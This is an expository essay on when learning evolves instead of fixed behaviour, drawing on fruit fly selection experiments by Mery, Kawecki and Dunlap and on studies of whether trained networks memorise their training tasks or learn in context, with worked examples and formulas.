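In a 1991 model, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated two kinds of predictability. An animal can use its own experience if conditions are predictable within its lifetime, and it can rely on inherited behaviour if they are predictable between generations, because what worked for its ancestors will work again. Stephens concluded that learning has an advantage when conditions change between generations but are predictable within each one.

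A simple case shows why both halves are necessary. Let $p$ be the probability that a fixed preference is right, $q$ the probability that learned behaviour is right, and $c$ the cost of learning in the same units. Selection favours learning when

$$q - c > p.$$

Suppose an animal lives for 20 days and eats one of two foods, A or B, each day. Each day exactly one of the foods is good, and the animal finds out which by eating. The fixed type always eats A. The learner guesses on the first day and from then on eats whichever food was good the day before. Learning reduces fitness by 0.1.

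| Which food is good | Fixed type, $p$ | Learner, $q$ | $q - c$ | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same all life; A in 90% of generations | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.875 | Fixed |
| Same all life; A in 50% of generations | 0.50 | 0.975 | 0.875 | Learning |
| New draw every day; A on 90% of days | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Fixed |
| New draw every day; A on 50% of days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Fixed |

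The learner wins only in the second row. In the third, a cleverer learner could keep a tally and settle on A, but it would then be right at most 90% of the time, which the fixed type manages without needing a memory. The first row is close, and the learner would win it by 0.925 to 0.90 if learning took only 0.05 off its score. But if the animal lived for only five days, the guess on the first day would bring $q$ down to 0.90, and learning would have no advantage even if it took nothing off the score.

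The inequality compares averages, which can mislead when a whole generation makes the same mistake. Growth multiplies over generations, as it does for the Kelly bettor. In the first row's case, suppose that eating the wrong food all its life halves an animal's number of offspring, while the learner's brain reduces its offspring by 4%. The fixed type then averages 0.95 of the maximum and the learner 0.948. But over 100 generations in which B is good ten times, the fixed line shrinks to 1/1,024 of its maximum possible size, and the learning line ends up about five times as large as the fixed line.

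### Flies that had to remember a bitter taste

*Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) describes an experiment that put wild-caught flies in conditions much like those in the second row. Each generation of 150 adults could lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter.

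That fruit was orange in odd-numbered generations and pineapple in even-numbered ones. If a fly lays a share $x$ of its eggs on orange, and its daughters have the same preference, the share laid in the right place is $x$ in one generation and $1-x$ in the next. Over two generations its line therefore grows in proportion to $x(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = \tfrac12$. The flies started at 58% orange, so changing their fixed preference could increase their growth over two generations by less than 3%, and to do much better they had to remember which fruit had been bitter that morning.

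There were eight selected populations and eight controls. The controls had the same alternation between orange and pineapple but were never exposed to quinine, so they had no way of telling which fruit to choose.

At the start, quinine in the first period had no detectable effect on where flies laid their eggs later. From generation 15 on, the selected flies consistently laid more eggs on the right fruit than the controls in the second period, and from generation 17 they also did so in the third. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 this gave the selected flies a 15% advantage in long-run growth per generation. Without quinine, the selected flies still made the same choices as the controls, so their inherited preference had not changed.

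Further tests measured learning speed and memory separately. Selected flies changed their preference after one 45-minute exposure to a bitter jelly, while controls needed three or five exposures, depending on the fruit. After five exposures, both groups avoided the bitter fruit equally when tested immediately. The controls stopped showing any effect within two hours, but the selected flies still avoided the fruit after three. The selected flies also did better with apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment.

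So the controls could learn if the training was long enough. Selection improved an ability the flies already had, making learning faster and longer-lasting, which is easier than producing learning in animals that have none. The experiment is still a better test than ordinary artificial selection, where the experimenter breeds from whichever animals pass a learning test. Here a fly could also have contributed more offspring by laying more eggs on both fruits, so selection would favour better learning only if it increased a fly's offspring overall.

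### Varying the two kinds of predictability

Mery and Kawecki's experiment varied only whether a cue was present. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) varied both sides of the inequality by changing how constant the best action was across generations, which determines $p$, and how reliably experience indicated that action, which limits $q$. Over 30 generations of fruit flies, they found that the evolution of learning depended on how these two factors interacted.

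The inequality predicts this. With a reliability of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, selection favours learning if the best action is the same in half of all generations, but not if it is the same in 90% of them. "More change" can mean either that the best action varies more between generations, which favours learning, or that experience goes out of date sooner, which doesn't. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) notes that models define change in markedly different ways, and that comparisons between living species rely on many uncheckable assumptions about past environments.

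Dunlap and Stephens later applied the idea to *what* animals learn. They paired quinine with a colour or an odour and varied how reliable each pairing was. After 40 generations, flies from populations where only the odour pairing had been reliable learned about odours more readily than before and about colours less readily. *Origins of Knowledge* connects this with the older finding that rats readily associate a taste with sickness, or a sight and sound with an electric shock. Animals can inherit a tendency to learn more readily from the kinds of experience that were reliable for their ancestors.

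Other work has extended the fly results. In *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitic wasp, researchers bred only from females that chose the colour on which they had been trained. According to *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, all four selected lines learned better within ten generations. Because this was direct artificial selection, it shows that the trait can change quickly but not that natural selection would favour it. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* reports that flies in a greenhouse, rather than a small box, also used what they had learned about the smells of apple and orange. The effect was about as large as in Mery and Kawecki's laboratory test.

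A direct follow-up on Dunlap's own populations is no longer possible. Dunlap's laboratory reports that they died out during the pandemic shutdown, though it is still analysing data from them (Cognition on the Wing, *experimental evolution of cognition*).

### Learning where the same choice always pays

One experiment seems to contradict this account. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003), the doctoral thesis that includes the work with Kawecki, describes fly populations kept in an environment where the best choice never changed. In one set, every generation was bred only from eggs laid on orange, and in another, only from eggs laid on pineapple. Half the populations in each set got quinine in the other fruit during the first period as a cue, and the other half got no cue.

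Learning improved in the populations with the quinine cue, even though a fixed preference would have been right every time. By generation 46, both the orange and the pineapple lines with quinine responded to training, and the lines without it did not.

The inequality still holds if $p$ measures how often the flies' inherited preference is right, rather than how constant the environment is. At the start, flies laid 42% of their eggs on pineapple. After 23 generations of selection for pineapple without quinine, they laid 47% there. Selection had not produced the perfect fixed policy, "always choose pineapple", even though that policy would be easy to program. While $p$ stayed near one half, even modest learning could help. A model that Mery cites predicts that this advantage disappears once the inherited preference approaches 100%, far above the level the flies reached.

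Learning also altered how fast the inherited preference evolved. The pineapple lines with quinine developed a stronger inherited preference for pineapple, about 55%, than those without. In the orange lines, learning slowed the change. Mery's explanation is that experience has the most effect on flies with no strong preference. Suppose that learning moves a fly with a 30% preference for the right fruit to 35%, but a fly with a 40% preference to 60%. Learning has widened a 10-point inherited difference to 25 points, so selection on it is stronger. If learning instead moves 80% to 90% and 90% to 95%, it halves the difference, so selection is weaker.

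The evidence has some weaknesses. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 wiped out 14 of the experiment's 39 populations, counting the controls. The pineapple lines also learned to avoid pineapple much better than they learned to avoid orange, the opposite of what each generation had needed to do. Mery tried several explanations but left the result unexplained.

### What learning costs

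The value of $q$ already includes some of the cost of learning. A bumblebee handles an unfamiliar flower slowly at first, and a fledgling often fails to get food, so both do worse until they have learned. The cost $c$ is what remains after counting these early losses, and researchers could look for it using the fly populations.

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested how well larvae from lines selected for learning ability competed for food. They put ten eggs from a selected or a control line in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, and counted how many of each survived to adulthood. With 125 mg of yeast, the selected and control lines did equally well. With 50 mg or 25 mg, the selected lines competed worse. Crosses between separate selected lines showed the same disadvantage, so inbreeding was not the cause. The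 larvae had not yet faced any learning task, so the disadvantage does not depend on the flies learning anything.

Using the ability to learn may reduce fitness more than merely having it. Mery trained flies every day for 24 days to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next, on a poor diet. The selected lines gradually laid fewer eggs than untrained flies from the same lines, while training did not reduce egg-laying in the control lines. By the end, the selected lines that still learned best laid the fewest eggs relative to their untrained relatives, but this correlation (−0.93) covers only five lines, and only two of them showed a clear fall in egg-laying. The quinine used in training might instead have been more toxic to the selected flies, though Mery thought this unlikely.

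Kawecki's group also found a trade-off between learning ability and lifespan. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well early in life, and that flies selected for learning had shorter lives.

These experiments show that $c$ is above zero and that it varies. They don't give a value to use in the inequality, because surviving larvae, eggs and days of life are in different units from correct choices. The larvae's disadvantage was undetectable when food was plentiful, so the same learning ability could be favoured in those conditions but not when food is scarce.

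### The environmental complexity thesis

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has defended a much broader claim, which he calls the environmental complexity thesis in *Naturalism and teleology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012), the opening chapter of a book first published in 1996. The thesis holds that the purpose of cognition is to help an agent cope with complicated surroundings. Learning is a natural example, since it lets an animal match its behaviour to conditions that vary.

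The thesis is too broad as a prediction about when learning evolves. The control flies faced the same alternation between orange and pineapple as the selected flies, but did not get better at learning. They lacked only a cue they could use to respond to the variation. Variety in the environment gives an animal a reason to behave flexibly, but the animal can do so only if it can observe something that indicates which behaviour is right.

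Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, raise a different objection. The usual examples are animals that already have bodies, senses and muscles for coping with a complex environment, and they doubt that the thesis explains how such bodies arose. On their view the complexity inside the animal matters too, since a body of many cells has to coordinate them before it can act as a unit. This is a good objection to the thesis as an account of how nervous systems began, but it has less force against the claim that complexity later favoured learning. The fly experiments can't decide whether the objection is right, because every fly started with a working brain.

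An animal's own behaviour also affects how much complexity it meets, which Bedau (1996) discusses in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*. Like the agent that never entered the cave, a fly that never lands on pineapple never finds out whether pineapple is bitter.

### The theorem and the flies

Kosoy's argument excludes the same useless kind of complexity by assuming that some computable policy is optimal. No such policy exists when a new random target arrives at every step, just as the learner gains nothing in the last row of the table.

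But her premise is stricter than selection requires. Suppose a coin toss decides every ten days, forever, which of two foods is good, and all the tosses are made in advance. Repeating what worked yesterday is right 95% of the time, against 50% for any fixed preference, so selection strongly favours learning. Yet the theorem doesn't apply, because the learner's regret is measured against the best conceivable policy, which has all the tosses built in and is always right. That regret stays at 0.05, and no computable policy can reduce it in the long run. Selection can still favour the learner because an animal only has to do better than its rivals, and none of them has the tosses built in.

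Selection can also favour learning in a computable environment. The rule "orange in odd generations, pineapple in even ones" is a very short program that would fit through the genomic bottleneck, but the flies had no inherited way of counting generations. Mery found that control flies laid 57% of their eggs on orange in generation 23, when eggs laid on orange counted, and 60% on orange in generation 46, when eggs laid on pineapple counted. Learning evolved because the flies' inherited behaviour couldn't follow the rule.

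Learning can be a disadvantage even when Kosoy's premises hold. In the slow-discount limit, early mistakes stop mattering, but maintaining a brain takes energy at every step. Take the block example, where targets change less and less often, and make each new target 0 with probability 95%. With probability 1 the sequence is still uncomputable, and the policy that repeats the last target still has vanishing regret. The policy "always play 0" is wrong on 5% of steps in the long run. If the memory needed to repeat the last target reduces the payoff by more than 0.05 per step, selection will favour "always play 0", which never learns.

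## When trained networks adapt and when they memorise

Training is the other selection process that Wentworth names. Some trained networks, like the fly with a fixed preference, store the answers to their training tasks in their weights. Others, like the fly that remembers, have a procedure for working out a new task from the data they receive, without any further change to their weights. Machine learning researchers call this in-context learning. A language model does it when it picks up an invented word game from three examples in the prompt.

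Networks are easier to study than flies in that researchers can set the exact number of training tasks. For simple tasks, they can also calculate the best possible behaviour and check how close a trained network comes to it.

### When the best policy is not to learn

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) uses a game with two slot machines. The first always pays 0. The second has an average payout $\mu$ that stays fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes around a mean of −1, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each pull of the second machine also adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. An agent that only pulls the first machine earns 0. Trying the second loses 1 per pull on average, but sometimes reveals that $\mu$ is positive.

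Suppose the agent tries the uncertain machine $n$ times and then stays with whichever machine looks better for the rest of its $T$ pulls. Its average total reward is

$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu > 0)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the trials. The best $n$ depends on all three quantities:

| Variation between lifetimes, $\sigma_p$ | Noise per pull, $\sigma_l$ | Pulls per lifetime, $T$ | Best number of trials | Average gain from trying |
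|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | about 230 | about 230 |

In the first row, the uncertain machine is almost never the better one, so learning about it isn't worthwhile. In the third row, it is better as often as in the second, but the noise is so large that the agent's life would end before it could tell which machine was better. A longer life makes learning worthwhile again.

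Lange and Sprekeler then trained small recurrent networks on 30,000 lifetimes each. The networks received their last action, their last reward and the time, but no information about how variable or noisy the machines were. After training, their behaviour fell into the two regimes the theory predicts. Some explored and then settled on the better machine, while others always chose the safe machine, even in lifetimes when the uncertain one paid more. The boundary between the regimes moved with the length of life, as the formula predicts.

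Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on the same game, with settings that made learning slightly better than not learning. Some learned to explore, but a large group never pulled the uncertain machine. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

A second experiment used a maze on a 6×6 grid with three invisible rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven. Reaching a reward sent the agent back to the start, so it could collect the same one repeatedly. Agents trained with a short lifetime walked straight to the small reward every time. Those trained with longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. When these searching agents had too little time left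 to reach their usual reward again, they switched to the small one, which was nearby. But agents did worse the more their lifetime in the test differed from the one they were trained with, so even the way they learned was partly hard-coded.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks on which they trained a transformer. This kind of network, which is behind current language models, predicts what comes next in a sequence by combining information from all its earlier parts.

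Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers $x$ and a target $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, and had to predict each target from the examples before it. The inputs and noise were new each time, but during training $w$ always came from a fixed pool of $M$ lists.

The researchers compared the network with two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy stores all $M$ lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. No strategy does better on the training tasks. The second strategy, ridge regression, is a standard statistical method that estimates $w$ from the examples alone. It is the best strategy when $w$ can be any list, with each number drawn from a bell curve.

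Suppose for simplicity that $w$ is a single number, the pool contains only 1 and −1, and the noise has variance 0.25, as in the experiment. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, the memorising strategy estimates $w$ at 0.999 and ridge regression only at 0.8. Suppose instead that the true $w$ is 0.3, which isn't in the pool. After ten examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.3$, the memorising strategy estimates $w$ at almost exactly 1, while ridge regression estimates it at 0.29.

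The memorising strategy uses its observations to identify which of the $M$ stored tasks it has been given. By the behavioural definition it therefore learns too, but only within those $M$ tasks. Ridge regression works for a far larger family of tasks.

With pools of up to 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, it moved towards ridge regression. To find where the switch happened, the researchers doubled and then quadrupled the training data without adding tasks. The extra data made the network less like ridge regression with pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but more like it with pools of 32,768 or more, including on tasks it had never seen.

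At that point, the networks that could solve new tasks fell short of the optimum for their training tasks. The memorising strategy would still have scored better in training, and training rewarded only that score. One possible explanation is that the networks had a blurred memory of the pool. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored task with a cloud of similar tasks, using the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred version.

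The network also doesn't seem to have run out of storage capacity. A pool of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 numbers, and a transformer of this design has about 1.6 million weights. Some of those weights are needed to compare stored tasks with the examples, but the number of bits needed to store the answers doesn't by itself force the network to generalise here.

The threshold did depend on the network's size, though. A smaller transformer, with about 200,000 weights, switched from memorising to adapting between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times longer didn't move the threshold. Adding layers or widening the small network raised the threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

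The threshold rose only moderately as tasks became more complicated, from roughly 16,000 tasks when $w$ had 8 numbers to 33,000 when it had 16 and 66,000 when it had 32. The number of stored tasks needed to cover the space of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the networks can't have succeeded by storing a task close to every new one.

### Fit against complexity

If memorising gives a better score, why doesn't training always find it? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complicated it is. They tested this on three problems:

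- predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, given the balls drawn so far
- the regression task that Raventós and colleagues used
- labelling an item that has already appeared, with its label, earlier in the sequence.

In the third problem, the memorising strategy is to recall the label from training and ignore the sequence. This is much closer to a hard-coded policy than the memorising strategy for regression is.

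Let $D$ be the number of tasks in the pool and $N$ the number of training steps. The account treats the network as if it were weighing two hypotheses, the memorising strategy and the generalising one. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G(D)^\beta\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising strategy's average error is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the Kolmogorov complexities of the two strategies. Nobody can compute the complexities exactly, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each strategy with several programs and used the smallest file size as the estimate. They fitted the other three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the networks' behaviour.

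The network's prediction is then a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising. That weight is 12% at $\eta = -2$, 50% at $\eta = 0$, and 88% at $\eta = 2$.

Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates. A program that stores a pool is longer than one that works for any task, so the network generalises. The first term then grows as the evidence for the better-fitting strategy builds up, and memorising eventually takes over. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the number of steps until this happens:

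$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were ½, doubling the complexity difference would quadruple the training time before the network memorises. A larger pool can also make the two strategies' predictions more alike, which shrinks $\Delta L$ and delays memorising further.

The researchers tested the formula on 72 combinations of network width, sequence length and task dimension, each with 11 training runs. They fitted the three numbers to part of the results and predicted the rest. For regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. It matched 92% of their classifications, and for the urns the rank correlation was 0.97. As predicted, behaviour changed abruptly near $\eta = 0$, and the time until memorising grew faster than the number of tasks, though the last two crossover points in that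 test departed from the predicted curve.

In wider networks the fitted $\beta$ was smaller, so complexity mattered less and the networks memorised more. A larger network therefore needs more varied training before it generalises.

The measure of complexity is the weakest part of the account. In three of the 72 combinations, the researchers had to multiply the compressed size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. The paper acknowledges that this size is only a rough guide to how hard a program is for a transformer to carry out. The formula describes behaviour on the training tasks, so it doesn't directly predict how well a network handles new ones.

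### Adaptation that appears and then fades

For pools of moderate size, the formula implies that a network will first adapt to new tasks and then lose that ability. Researchers had already observed this, and Wurgaft and colleagues trace the first observation to Chan and colleagues in 2022. A year later, Singh and colleagues showed that a network could learn to copy the right label from its examples and then stop doing so with enough further training. Its training score kept improving in the meantime, because that score didn't measure how well it handled new tasks.

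Raventós and colleagues thought this would not happen with large pools, however long training went on, because above their threshold the networks only moved closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree. After 100,000 steps, their networks trained on pools of 256 and 512 tasks still handled new tasks well. But as training went on, these networks approached both strategies, and the memorising strategy faster.

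That result is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on a measure of relative distance. Suppose the two strategies are a distance of 1 apart. A network's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and its distance from the memorising strategy falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Its score on a scale from 0 (generalising) to 1 (memorising) rises from 0.30 to 0.375, even though it now matches ridge regression more closely. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to move away from ridge regression eventually, but they didn't train them long enough to see it.

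The networks also tended to get stuck partway to memorising, although according to the formula they should eventually memorise completely. Gradually reducing the size of the training steps helped in some runs, but the effect was fragile. In one regression experiment, it worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but failed with one of 5,000.

### The circuit that forms first

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside the networks and found two thresholds that may settle the dispute. Each task was a Markov chain with ten states, in which the chance of moving to any state depends only on the current one. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from a pool of $K$ chains.

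The generalising circuit finds the earlier places in the sequence where the current state occurred and averages what came next, which works for any chain. The memorising circuit condenses the sequence into a summary that identifies one of the stored chains, then looks up that chain's probabilities. To check this, the researchers took the summary from a sequence produced by one chain and put it into a network that was processing a sequence from another. The network then made predictions for the first chain.

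The lower threshold was about 94 chains. Below it, networks never acquired the general method and memorised the pool. Just above it, they generalised first and memorised later. Above the upper threshold, if it exists, networks would keep generalising however long they trained. The researchers estimate this threshold at about 7,000 chains, extrapolating from how quickly the delay before memorising grew as they added chains. A second extrapolation gave about 5,000, so the figure is uncertain.

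The two thresholds have different causes. The upper threshold seems to come from the network's limited capacity, mostly in the part that turns the summary back into a chain's probabilities. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from this part cut the threshold to a tenth of its value.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. The generalising circuit takes about the same number of steps to form whatever the size of the pool, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever circuit currently predicts better gets more weight in the network's output, and so a larger share of the next adjustments. If one circuit supplies 90% of the output, it receives adjustments nine times as strong as the other's, other things being equal. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

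Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how quickly the networks learned to generalise or memorise. When they slowed the training of the generalising circuit without changing what the network could compute, the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the current chain, which made memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds, all with a pool of 94 chains. Some developed the generalising circuit early, and the others still lacked it after 50,000 steps.

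The account based on fit and complexity does not fully explain these results. Slowing one circuit down changed which strategy the network acquired, although it changes neither strategy's error on the training tasks nor the length of its program. The formula could match this result only with different fitted values. It predicts very well how a given kind of network will divide its behaviour between the two strategies, but the training process is part of the reason for that division.

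### Is it the number of tasks that matters?

Adding tasks to a pool usually leaves less training data for each of them, so the number of tasks may not be what causes the switch. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two factors. The networks kept retrieving stored tasks as the pool grew if the data per task stayed constant, but switched if it shrank. Widening the networks from 32 to 512 units delayed the switch but did not prevent it.

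This does not fit well with the results of Raventós and colleagues, whose networks moved further from memorising when they got four times as much data per task. The size of the pools or the kind of task may explain the difference. In the account of Gibson and colleagues, more training per task would lead to memorising only below the upper threshold, which is at least compatible with both results.

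*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also supports the broad pattern, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The error on new tasks rises during training if the pool of training tasks is small and falls steadily if it is large. Tasks with more dimensions need a larger pool.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the training pool from 24 to 192 tasks while holding the total number of training prompts at 1.2 million. It compares a learner whose internal features are fixed with one that can adapt them. For both, a larger pool narrows the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones. The learner with fixed features gets better at new tasks but worse at its training tasks, whereas the other mainly gets better at new tasks. So a learner can get better at generalising without getting much worse at its training tasks.

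A pool can also contain many tasks but little variety. A network trained on a thousand lists $w$ that differ only in their first number learns nothing about the other seven. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. With suitable diversity, a network can handle tasks that had zero probability in training. Diversity also sped up training, because the network first learned what the tasks had in common and then quickly learned their differences.

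### What a theorem about optima leaves out

Kosoy's argument and these experiments share the idea that an agent will learn if its surroundings contain more useful variety than it can store. An endless series of tasks from a pool can count as a single environment, as the ForkWorld episodes do. The best policy for the series recognises each task as quickly as possible and uses what it has stored about the pool.

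But every pool in these experiments was finite, so a program of finite length could contain it. A theorem about optimal policies of unlimited length would therefore predict memorising whenever memorising scores better. The networks that learned to solve new tasks did so because training failed to find the optimum. A limit on capacity, a preference for simple strategies or the order in which circuits formed kept them from reaching it, and Kosoy's premises include none of these.

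Her assumption of infinite complexity may still be a useful idealisation. If every task is new, there is no pool to memorise, and the general method is optimal. Raventós and colleagues compared their networks, which were trained on finite pools, with ones trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Above the threshold, the two kinds improved in much the same way during training and reached similar accuracy. For the larger transformer, a pool of about 33,000 tasks was enough to have nearly the same effect as an unlimited supply.

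Training can also miss the optimum in the other direction. In the slot-machine game, many of Lange and Sprekeler's networks never explored, even though exploring would have earned them more. Because they never explored, they got no evidence that exploring was better, and exploring slightly more can lower an agent's reward unless it also uses what it finds. The premise that selection tends to find the best policy can therefore fail even in a game whose best policy can be written in a few lines.

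The length of an agent's life also matters. Kosoy's result is for the slow-discount limit, where an agent can take as long as it needs to learn, so it has no case like the third row of the table, where the agent gets 100 pulls of a noisy machine.

The transformer experiments don't involve traps or a need to give up reward for information, because the networks only predict, and a wrong prediction doesn't change what they see next. Lange and Sprekeler's agents do have to explore, but in small games without permanent damage. The thresholds are also hard to apply to language models, as Raventós and colleagues point out, because nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.
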